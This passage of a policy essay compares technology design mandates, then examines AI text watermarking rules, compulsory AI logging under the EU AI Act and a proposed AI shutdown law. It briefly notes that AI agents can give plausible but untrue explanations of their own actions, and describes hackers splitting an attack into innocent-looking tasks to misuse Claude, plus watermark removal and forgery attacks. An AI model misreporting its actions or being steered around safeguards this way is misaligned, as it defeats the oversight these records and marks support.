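| CALEA wiretap access | No | No, but callers can use their own encryption | Yes, such as internet calls until 2007 | Yes: calls and lists of targets | Late and costly; worked best on mobile networks; hackers reached some intercept systems |
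| Printer tracking dots | No | Not easily | Yes, such as ordinary inkjets | Some: a page can reveal its printer | Lasted for decades; no count of forgers caught |
| Broadcast flag | No | Yes, with skill or altered software | Yes: older tuners | No | A court struck it down before it took effect |
| Smartphone locks | Yes | Yes, by turning it off | Yes at first, fewer each year | Little: control of one phone | Thefts fell, but the fall began before the law applied |
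| V-chip | Yes, for some parents | No need: it is off until set up | Yes: older and very small sets | No | Lasted, but 7% of parents used it in 2001 |
| Seat-belt interlock | Yes, though many drivers hated it | Yes, easily | Yes: older cars | No | Belt use doubled at first; Congress banned the rule |
| Truck logging devices | Little for drivers | Yes, by illegal tampering | Yes: trucks with pre-2000 engines | Yes: driver data and a route into the truck | Fewer hours violations, but no measured fall in crashes |

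The columns that track success depend on whether success means that a feature lasted or that it reduced the harm that justified the rule. Five of the seven features lasted, all but the flag and the interlock. Reducing the harm is a harder test. Phone locks have the strongest case for passing it, although the mandate itself may have contributed little.

Benefit to the user does not predict whether a feature lasts. Wiretap access, the dots and truck loggers have all lasted though they do little for the people who use the product, while Congress banned the interlock, which could save a driver's life. Benefit seems more relevant to whether people leave a feature switched on, but it still has to outweigh the trouble the feature causes. A phone lock hardly affects its owner unless the phone is stolen, whereas the interlock interfered with every journey.

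Ease of removal matters mainly when people have a reason to remove the feature. Phone owners could turn off the lock but had little reason to, while truck drivers could lose income by keeping honest logs. The harm from a few removals also varies. A thief usually can't tell which phones have the lock turned off, so the lock can still deter theft if most owners leave it on. With the broadcast flag, a single unprotected copy could have supplied everyone online.

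The availability column explains little because the answer is "yes" in every row, at least at first. Availability may still affect how well a feature works, as the rise in Samsung robberies suggests. Access for outsiders is associated with security problems, but not with whether a mandate survives. Wiretap systems and truck loggers both created valuable access, and both mandates are still in force.

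The pattern that fits best combines two columns. A mandate runs into trouble when the people who have to use the feature dislike it and can easily disable it. This accounts for the interlock and the tampering with truck logs, but not the flag, which failed because the FCC lacked the authority to require it.

### How little seven cases can prove

That pattern is only a hypothesis, because it comes from the same cases that seem to support it. Four yes-or-no columns allow 16 combinations, and there are only seven cases. A column unrelated to success, with a 50% chance of matching it in each case, would still match in at least five of the seven about 23% of the time. With four such columns, the chance that at least one would match that well is about 64%.

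The choice of cases is a bigger problem than their number. Disputes produce court rulings, audits and newspaper stories, so features that work without dispute are less likely to be noticed. The table omits air bags, for example. In 1984 the US transport secretary required automatic crash protection in new cars, and manufacturers eventually met the requirement by fitting air bags to all of them. Replacing the interlock with air bags would remove one failure from the table.

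The entries also involve judgement. Drivers in 1974 might have denied that the interlock benefited them, and anyone who knows the outcome may be tempted to settle such doubts in whichever way fits it.

A better sample would start from a complete list, such as every equipment rule that NHTSA and the FCC adopted over thirty years. It would also include proposals they dropped and schemes that governments promoted but didn't require, such as the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to obtain the key. Researchers would define the columns and the test of success in advance, and people who didn't know the outcomes would fill in the columns.

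Each case would also need measurements from before the rule and a comparison group the rule didn't affect. The truck study had both because large carriers had adopted the devices early. Regulators could create such comparisons by introducing a requirement in stages, starting with randomly chosen companies.

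## Can a legal requirement make AI output traceable?

A law can make a company mark its AI system's output because the company controls the software that generates it. The law has much less power over what happens to the output afterwards. People reword text, take screenshots and post files on websites that discard the metadata. Even a mark that survives this is useful only to someone who can check for it. In the first four months of the EU's marking rule, the largest providers made real progress on marking text but did little to let the public check for the marks.

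### What the EU, California and China require

The EU's marking rule, Article 50(2) of the AI Act, requires providers to use marking methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), notes exemptions for systems that only help with editing or do not substantially change the user's input, and for systems that the law authorises for detecting or preventing crime.

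The Act doesn't name a technique. The detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the EU published in June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission describes the Code as a "legally certain pathway" to showing compliance. CALEA's safe harbour worked in a similar way, except that the telephone industry wrote its own standard.

According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, providers that sign the Code agree to:

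- attach signed metadata recording whether AI generated or altered the content
- add an imperceptible watermark
- keep any metadata marks already in material that users feed into the system, as far as is feasible, and forbid users to strip metadata from the output
- offer a free way to detect their marks
- make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that nobody has to try every provider's tool in turn.

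AI providers may also keep fingerprints or logs of their output and check suspicious content against them. IPTC says no existing technology is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable at once. The EU has therefore set a deadline for traceability that engineers can only partly deliver, as Congress did for wiretapping with CALEA.

California's AI Transparency Act doesn't cover text. The 2024 version required providers to put a hidden mark in AI-generated images, audio and video, giving the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers also had to offer a free public detection tool. Amendments in September 2026 rewrote many of these duties.

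China acted first. Its internet regulator and three other agencies issued labelling measures in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must add visible labels to content that might mislead people and put hidden labels in file metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell viewers when they find one.

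| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Text | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Hidden mark | Metadata and watermark, under the Code | A mark that is very hard to remove, as far as is feasible | Metadata; watermark optional |
| Duty on platforms to look for marks | None in Article 50(2) | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |

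### What the large providers did

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in August 2026 that it would watermark text from new models for users everywhere. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company did this to comply with the AI Act and had no durable way yet to limit the watermark to one region. So a European rule now affects what an American or Indian customer receives.

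The mark covers Claude's apps, its programming tools and the interface other companies use to build on the models. It also covers Claude models that customers use through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. When Claude makes a supported type of file, such as a PNG image, it attaches signed metadata under C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use.

Anthropic finished most of the work on older models close to the deadline. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still listed four older models without full marking. The 3 December version lists text watermarks for all 19 models in its table, but for six of the older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings.

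OpenAI was more cautious. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October, states that text watermarking and detection are still early technologies with "significant limitations". *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex in the EU over the following weeks. For companies that build on its models, the watermark would be off by default, but they could turn it on anywhere in the world. Some of these companies may have their own marking duties under the Act.

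Google had a head start with its existing watermark, SynthID. Search Engine Journal reports that SynthID marks text from the Gemini app and website, and that Google signed the Code on 24 July. Google warned that adding more rules while the technology is still developing could undermine Europe's competitiveness.

| Provider | Where it marks text | Who can check text for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Worldwide, in supported models | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers, and some businesses |
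| OpenAI | EU users of ChatGPT and Codex; elsewhere only if a business customer turns it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Gemini app and website | A restricted group |

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the Code, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral are among the 103, but xAI, Midjourney and DeepSeek are not. Those three must still obey the Act if they serve the EU market, but they have to show compliance some other way.

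Enforcement has barely begun. On 28 October, Poland opened what 凤凰网 describes as the first fully established national enforcement body. It can inspect companies, order them to correct violations and fine them. The EU's common technical standards for marks and detectors were still unfinished when the grace period ended.

### How a word-choice watermark works

Pictures contain a lot of fine detail that viewers can't see, so a program can hide a mark there. Text has almost no such detail. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, Goedecke (2026) calls text a "very compressed medium" in which readers notice nearly any change.

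A language model's word choices can carry a watermark. The model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. In Anthropic's example, a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally, a random number determines the choice. A watermarking program instead uses a secret key to influence it, thousands of times over a long text.

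The simplest version to explain uses lists of favoured words:

1. Before the model chooses a word, the program combines the secret key with the preceding word or words. The result picks out part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as favoured.
2. The program raises the chance that the model will choose a favoured word. The list changes at every step, so no word is always favoured.
3. A detector that has the key works out the same lists from the finished text and counts how many words were favoured. It doesn't need the user's prompt.

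Someone who writes without the key will hit a favoured word about a quarter of the time, by luck. The detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

Here g is the number of favoured words, T is the length of the text and p is the share of favoured words expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured words over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation in the count.

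In a text of 200 words with p = 0.25, chance alone would produce about 50 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the text has 90 favoured words, z is 40 / 6.1, or about 6.5. If the user then rewords it and the count falls to 70, z drops to about 3.3.

At a threshold of 4, the detector would miss the reworded text. It would also flag about 6,200 of every 100 million unmarked texts, based on an exact count for texts of this length. The standard bell curve gives only about 3,200 because it underestimates how often rare results occur. A lower threshold would catch the reworded text but wrongly flag many more writers' work.

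Detection depends as much on length as on editing. If 45% of the words are favoured, as in the original text, a 50-word passage has a z-score of only about 3.3, while an 800-word passage has one of about 13. Quadrupling the number of words doubles the score. A long report can therefore lose much of its watermark and still trigger the detector, while a short social media post may never trigger it.

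### Claude's method and the effect on quality

The favoured-word method distorts the text a little because it makes some words more likely than the model would have made them. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, describes Claude's mark this way, but Anthropic's account, published a day later, describes a different design. Claude's mark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text draws several candidate words from the model's own probabilities and chooses among them in a small tournament, whose outcome depends partly on the key.

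SynthID-Text belongs to a family of methods that began with a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working at OpenAI in 2022. Aaronson's rule can mark text without changing the model's probabilities. The model gives each candidate word a probability q. The program uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, then picks the word with the highest r^(1/q).

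Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key gives them r values of 0.5 and 0.7. Raising each r to the power of 1 divided by the word's probability gives about 0.32 and 0.41, so the program picks "grey", which has the higher result. Across many contexts it still picks "overcast" 60% of the time, as the unmarked model would. But the words it picks tend to have high r values, whereas words a person chose would average 0.5, and the detector checks for that difference.

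Some writers objected that any watermark must make the prose worse. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, replies that the model was already choosing at random among many acceptable texts. This is a good answer for methods that preserve the model's output probabilities. When Google DeepMind watermarked part of Gemini's traffic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts rejected the claim that watermarking makes text worse.

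The effect of watermarking on security is less settled. Hale (2026), in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, reports that researchers warn watermarking can change how a model behaves and make it less secure. User ratings would not reveal this problem, because nearly everyone could be satisfied with a model that breaks a safety rule slightly more often. Providers would have to run their safety tests with the watermark switched on.

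### Does proofreading put an AI mark on human writing?

The most common complaint about Claude's watermark was that it would mark text people had written themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gave the example of a press office that uses Claude only to tidy up, translate or format its own press release. Stan points out that the AI Act exempts standard editing, and that the Commission gives grammar correction as an example. On this view, Anthropic is marking the kind of text that legislators chose to exempt.

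Anthropic answers that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. When someone asks Claude only to correct grammar, the only right choice for most words is the one already there. In the favoured-word example, if Claude changes 10 words in a 200-word text and all 10 happen to be favoured, the expected total of favoured words is about 57.5 and z is about 1.2, which is too low for any sensible detector to flag.

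So the complaint is mostly wrong about light proofreading but right about heavier help. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a novelist who has a chapter translated gets text that is watermarked throughout. Anthropic concedes that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Signed metadata is even less precise, because it records that Claude processed the file regardless of what Claude changed.

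The damage depends on how people read the result. It is fair to say that Claude was probably involved in a translated chapter, but a teacher, editor or employer with a detector may wrongly conclude that a machine wrote it. Anthropic also attracted more anger than Google, although Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) observes that Google already seemed to be doing something similar with Gemini.

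### How well do the marks survive?

OpenAI has published the most useful figures for a text watermark that a large provider is introducing. OpenAI measures length in tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which average about three-quarters of a word. It set the detector to falsely flag about 1% of unmarked passages. Rijo reports the results for length, and a South Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입*, gives those for editing.

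| Passage | Share the detector found |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens on psychology | About 80% |
| 400 tokens on psychology | About 95% |
| 400 tokens in the editing test, before any change | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of the words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% of the words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

Detection was "substantially lower" for subjects such as mathematics, where writers have less choice of words. Code has a similar problem, though programmers can still vary names and comments.

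Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a large share of accusations can be false when people wrote most of the texts themselves. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of about 400 tokens, 100 of them written by ChatGPT. If nobody has edited the watermarked essays, the detector finds 92 of them and wrongly flags about 9 of the other 900. If the cheats have replaced a quarter of the words, it finds only 17 and still flags the same 9, so about a third of the accused students would be innocent.

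Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. In one set of experiments, people thoroughly rewrote watermarked text, and the detector could still detect the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Faint traces of a watermark add up over a longer passage, so this result is consistent with OpenAI's figures, but the experiments used a different watermark and the numbers aren't directly comparable.

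Someone who sets out to remove a watermark from text will usually succeed. Aaronson accepts that this takes only "a little extra work", and cites a theoretical result that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark for language models can be foolproof. Researchers have made progress on watermarks in the meaning of a text instead of its individual words. These should be harder to remove, but they come with no mathematical guarantee.

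Forgery would be worse than removal for the person it targets, since a forged mark could make genuine writing look artificial. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) found that they could forge or remove the marks of several leading designs for less than $50, with an average success rate above 80%. Those designs were mostly related to the favoured-word method, so the figure doesn't apply directly to Claude or ChatGPT, but the attacks show that a secret key alone doesn't make a mark trustworthy.

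Signed metadata, by contrast, is hard to forge but easy to strip. The Code therefore requires both kinds of mark, and OpenAI puts both on its images for the same reason.

### Who can check?

A mark helps readers only if they can check for it. Checking is becoming easier for images and audio. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that checks images and, since 31 July 2026, audio files made with OpenAI's products. Anthropic has a free tool for checking the metadata in files.

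The public still can't check whether text is AI-generated, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict access to their text detectors. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson had welcomed the EU's rule but was "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools when the grace period ended. Aaronson's academic colleagues had been asking for a way to catch students who use AI to cheat, but Google's watermark was of limited use to them because they couldn't test for it.

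The companies have a reasonable argument for being slow to open their detectors to the public. OpenAI cites the risk of missed marks and false alarms, and the essay example shows how easily a careless user could ruin somebody's reputation. A public detector would also let people trying to remove a mark check whether they had succeeded. But IPTC describes the Code's detection commitment as a free service for the public. Anthropic considers its restricted access consistent with the Code, and regulators have not yet said whether they agree.

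Even open detectors would not be enough to make AI output traceable while each provider runs its own. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same freely available model for customers. Each marks its output with its own key, so a reader who sees a suspicious post would have to check it with a hundred detectors. Under the Code, signatories have until February 2027 to set up either a shared system that sends each query to the right detector or a public signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use.

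Most people will never consult a detector. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) describes someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark, even though the provider has fully complied with Article 50(2). The mark only helps such people if the app they are using reads it and tells them.

AI marks resemble the broadcast flag, which had no effect unless receivers responded to it. The FCC regulated those receivers, but the EU has instead regulated the AI providers that mark the content. Its Code stops those providers from stripping metadata, but Article 50(2) does not apply to a social network that strips it.

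In 2025, with no legal duty in Europe or America, tests found that AI output often lacked adequate marks or labels. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marks in 38%. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), the Washington Post used a video made with OpenAI's Sora, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. If these two rates still held and were independent, fewer than 5% of generated items would reach a viewer with a warning. The EU's rule should increase marking by generators, while China's measures and, from January, California's law on platforms address labelling by platforms.

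### A mark that identifies a model, not a person

Printer tracking dots can lead the police to one machine and often to its buyer. The text watermarks are much less precise. Anthropic says its mark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or their chats, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. An investigator who found Claude's mark in a blackmail letter would learn only that the writer may be one of Claude's many millions of users.

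This could change, because a mark can hold more than a yes-or-no answer. Aaronson agreed with a reader that a watermark could identify the specific model and include "a few bits of additional information", and he called a time stamp an interesting idea. The identifier and time of creation in California's original law are similar to what Xerox's dots record.

The companies' promises are more public than the arrangement for the dots ever was, and the Code partly supports them by discouraging privacy-sensitive information in the metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. But police use of the dots soon spread beyond counterfeiting, so a ban on identifying users through AI marks would protect them better than a company's description of its current design.

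The dots were also harder to remove, because they were printed on paper, whereas a chatbot's customer receives the answer as editable text.

### What marking costs, and whether ordinary users are enough

Marking text adds very little to the cost of producing it. Anthropic reports that marking has a negligible effect on speed and uses no extra tokens. Checking for a mark also takes much less computation than the main alternative, running a suspicious text through every model a company has ever offered. Running detectors, deciding who may use them and dealing with mistaken accusations probably cost more, and part of that cost falls on schools and publishers.

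Companies' biggest fear was losing customers. OpenAI had built and tested Aaronson's watermark years earlier, but its leaders decided not to use it, mainly because they worried that users would move to a rival that didn't mark its text. A single company had good reason not to mark its text alone, even if marking would have been good for everyone. A mandate removes much of that reason by binding rivals too, and OpenAI's change of course suggests that the mandate worked. The case for compulsion is stronger here than it was for smartphone locks, because phone makers already had customers who wanted them.

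Supporters also argue that marks are useful even if they can be removed. Aaronson concedes that people can strip them, but endorses the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that they will do more good than harm, because most people who paste an AI answer into an essay, a product review or a news site will not bother to disguise it. The FCC defended the broadcast flag with a similar argument.

The argument is persuasive where each evader does limited harm. If one student removes the mark, the detector can still catch others who leave it in. The argument is weaker for the fraud and election fakes that legislators used to justify marking. A single convincing fake can reach millions of people, and the person who makes it has a strong reason to remove the mark or use a model that never adds one. Against such fakes, marks may help mainly by letting careful publishers show where their own pictures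 came from.

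## What would compulsory AI logs record, and who else could read them?

Investigators need a log to find out why an AI system rejected a job applicant or whether a person checked the decision, because a watermark can show at most which company's model produced a text. The EU will require high-risk systems to log events, which is much less than keeping a copy of every conversation. But AI companies already store conversations for their own purposes, and news publishers have obtained millions of them from OpenAI through a lawsuit.

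### What the EU requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help the provider notice risks and monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer, the organisation using the system, supervise it.

The Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The log must include when each use started and ended, which database the software searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. For other systems, the Act doesn't specify what data to log. AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that this depends on the system's purpose and the assessment of its risks.

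Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Who holds the log depends on where the system runs. A software company that hosts a recruitment tool would usually have the log, while an employer that runs the tool on its own computers might have the only copy.

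Most chatbot conversations fall outside these duties because a general chatbot isn't high-risk unless someone markets or adapts it for a use such as recruitment. The July 2026 amendments also narrowed the rules for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that software that only adds convenience or improves performance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health.

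Two draft technical standards add some detail. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft of May 2026, defines an event as any change of state, including an expected change that doesn't happen. The log should let an authority verify that the system matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its provider would have to keep the logs until someone could identify and attribute that harm. This might take far longer than six months.

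The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists events to log, such as software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks and user requests. It acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reviewed both standards in June, when neither was final. The European one is due to be published on 30 May 2027, six months before the first logging duties apply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must then review the standard before companies that follow it are presumed to comply. Telephone carriers had ten months under CALEA and missed the deadline.

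### Event logs and transcripts

Suppose a recruitment system scores an application. An event log might record that version 4.1 gave application 8817 a score of 62 at 10:42, and that a recruiter confirmed the rejection eight seconds later. A transcript would add the whole CV, the recruiter's instructions and everything the model wrote.

| | Event log | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Typical contents | Time, software version, result, who checked it | Everything the user entered and the system answered |
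| What an investigator can establish | Which version ran, what it decided, how long the human check took | Also what the user asked for and what information the model had |
| What a thief learns | Who used the system, when and with what result | Possibly medical, legal or business secrets |
| Does Article 12 require it? | Yes, for high-risk systems | Not in general, but face recognition logs must include inputs that led to a match |

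The short entry is enough to find every application that version 4.1 scored, and an eight-second check suggests that the recruiter didn't read the CV. But the entry isn't enough to explain the score, so the employer would also need to keep the application.

Event logs can still be sensitive. A job applicant may not want anyone to see a low score, and a face match shows where a person was at a particular time. Even a record of who had printed a document narrowed the search for the source of the Winner leak to six people.

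### Why investigators want more than events

Transcripts are most useful against deliberate misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations, splitting the work into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It could hardly have done this without stored records linking one session to another.

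The EU's logging duty would not have produced the records Anthropic needed to recognise an attack. An event log might have shown unusual activity across several accounts, but Anthropic needed the content of the requests. The safety case is therefore strongest for recording content, which is more intrusive and which the EU does not generally require. Anthropic also had its own reasons to keep records, so a mandate would matter mainly for companies that would otherwise keep too few.

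AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, make it harder to reconstruct what happened. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent chooses its own methods, can recruit other AI systems and can make payments. If asked why it did something, it will give a plausible explanation that may not be true. Investigators can't rely on that explanation, so they need a record of the agent's actions, including each program it called and each permission it used.

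Knowledge about an agent is also spread among several companies. The developer knows the model's weaknesses, another company adapts the model, and the customer knows the task. Reed and colleagues conclude that none of them has complete information. A shared task number would let an investigator join their logs, but it would also let anyone with access to all the logs track a customer from company to company.

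*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls record too little for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from failed supervision. The paper proposes a minimum record of the interaction between the person and the AI. If an agent pays a false invoice, for example, an ordinary log may show that a clerk clicked "approve", but it won't show whether the agent told the clerk that the supplier's bank details had changed.

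### What logs cost

Storing the logs would be cheap. Suppose a provider handles one billion exchanges a day and stores 2 kilobytes for each, enough for about 300 words. That comes to 2 terabytes a day, or about 366 terabytes in six months. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping six months of logs costs about $7,300 a month. If long documents and pictures made the average exchange a hundred times larger, storage would cost about $730,000 a month, which a provider of that size could easily afford.

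Published estimates of compliance costs are also modest. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that documentation and record-keeping would together cost €4,390 for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 2.6% of the development cost. Their estimate predates the final Act and the draft standards.

The larger expense comes from controlling access to the records, answering legal demands and paying for any breach. In August 2025 an OpenAI engineer estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million conversations would take one person three to four weeks, working on it a fifth of the time, plus computing costs. The News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers suing OpenAI, counted at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences by July 2026 in the dispute over the company's chat records and training data.

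### The fight over ChatGPT's records

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and it wanted chat records to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced them. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. On 13 May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused on 16 May (Wang, 2025).

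According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered free and paid accounts for individuals and small teams. It also covered most companies that build on OpenAI's models, but not enterprise or university customers of ChatGPT. Some businesses have agreements under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers, so OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

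The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to save new chats on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue saving chats from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named, most of them news sites.

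The publishers also wanted to read the chats. They first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and later 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, then proposed to hand over only the ones that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

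Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the judges considered three safeguards sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order on how the parties could use the data. OpenAI had cited a case about secret wiretaps to argue for stronger protection, but Stein rejected the comparison because users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that the company could lawfully keep them. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

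Removing identifying details was difficult. The version OpenAI delivered in December 2025 contained 19 billion redactions, around a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. People can mention their employer, illness or street anywhere in a chat, so redaction light enough to preserve the evidence may leave them identifiable. An event log is easier to redact because a program can delete the field that contains the user's name.

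The publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting chats even after the May 2025 order. They say the company had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample as a result, and they have asked the court for sanctions. OpenAI replied in August 2026 that the publishers had mischaracterised events, as the legal publisher Mealey's reported in *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

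The preservation order was a temporary duty in one lawsuit, not a mandated design feature, but courts could treat compulsory logs the same way. Even if legislators set a six-month minimum and intend the logs only for safety investigations, a judge may order a company to keep them for years and give them to its opponent in a lawsuit.

### Are logs like wiretaps?

Chats have also leaked without a court order. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to the internet. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek was storing the data because of a logging mandate.

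Like wiretap systems, logs hold information that outsiders want. The Salt Typhoon hackers copied information about court-ordered surveillance. The log of a police face recognition system could be just as useful to a foreign spy, who might learn from it whom the police had recognised and where.

The main difference is that CALEA requires live access, whereas Article 12 requires neither live access nor a connection to the police. Someone who steals an AI log gets a record of past events. An intruder who stayed in the system could read new entries as they arrived, but couldn't use an event log to listen to conversations it doesn't record.

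How much risk the mandate adds depends on what the company would have stored anyway. A chatbot provider that already keeps transcripts adds little risk by also recording times and software versions. But if a face recognition system would otherwise discard its matches, the law creates a new store of sensitive data. Employers may also find new uses for compulsory records, as some trucking companies did with driver data. For example, they could use a log of who checked each decision to time their staff.

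### Making the records less dangerous

The evidence is strongest for short retention. The preservation order did not affect customers whose prompts OpenAI never stored, and a thief can't steal those prompts later. But deletion also harms people with a legitimate claim. The publishers say they can no longer get billions of deleted or compressed chats, and a rejected job applicant may not suspect bias until the six months are over. A logging requirement also rules out zero retention for the data it covers, which is a good reason to require few fields and to leave out transcripts unless a specific risk justifies them.

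Encryption protects the data if somebody copies a disk without the key. It protects much less against an intruder who takes over an authorized employee's account, and not at all against a court order to a company that holds the key. OpenAI says it kept the chats it saved under the 2025 order in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. This reduces the number of people who can misuse the data, but the evidence for it is OpenAI's own description.

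The draft international standard would also bar third parties from receiving logs unless they had permission and could guarantee secure storage and later deletion, according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025). A court could presumably still set its own terms.

Independent custody would also help guard against a company altering its own records. US regulators accuse a support line of erasing truckers' driving time on request, and an AI provider facing a large claim would be similarly tempted. The provider could send an outside body a daily fingerprint of its log, a short number calculated from the contents that changes if anyone edits them, without showing it the log itself. This would expose later changes, but not events that the system failed to record. Depositing a full copy would also protect against deletion, but it would give intruders a second place to steal the log from.

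## Would a compulsory shutdown capability work, and who could misuse it?

Unlike marks and logs, a shutdown capability lets someone stop an AI system. A bill in the US Congress would require the largest providers to have one. They can already switch off the models they host, so the technical requirement would probably change little. Allowing a government official to order a shutdown would change more.

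California came close to a similar requirement in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. The bill gave no agency emergency power to order a shutdown, though the attorney general could have gone to court.

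Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, a decision discussed in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026. Within 90 days of its enactment, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to write rules for the companies it covers. According to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a company must be able to do four things:

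1. Stop inference, so that the model produces no more output.
2. End users' access to the model.
3. Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS identifies as a risk.
4. Shut the system down.

The bill doesn't explain how the fourth action differs from the first. DHS would also publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system, but these are due after 180 days, three months later than the binding rules.

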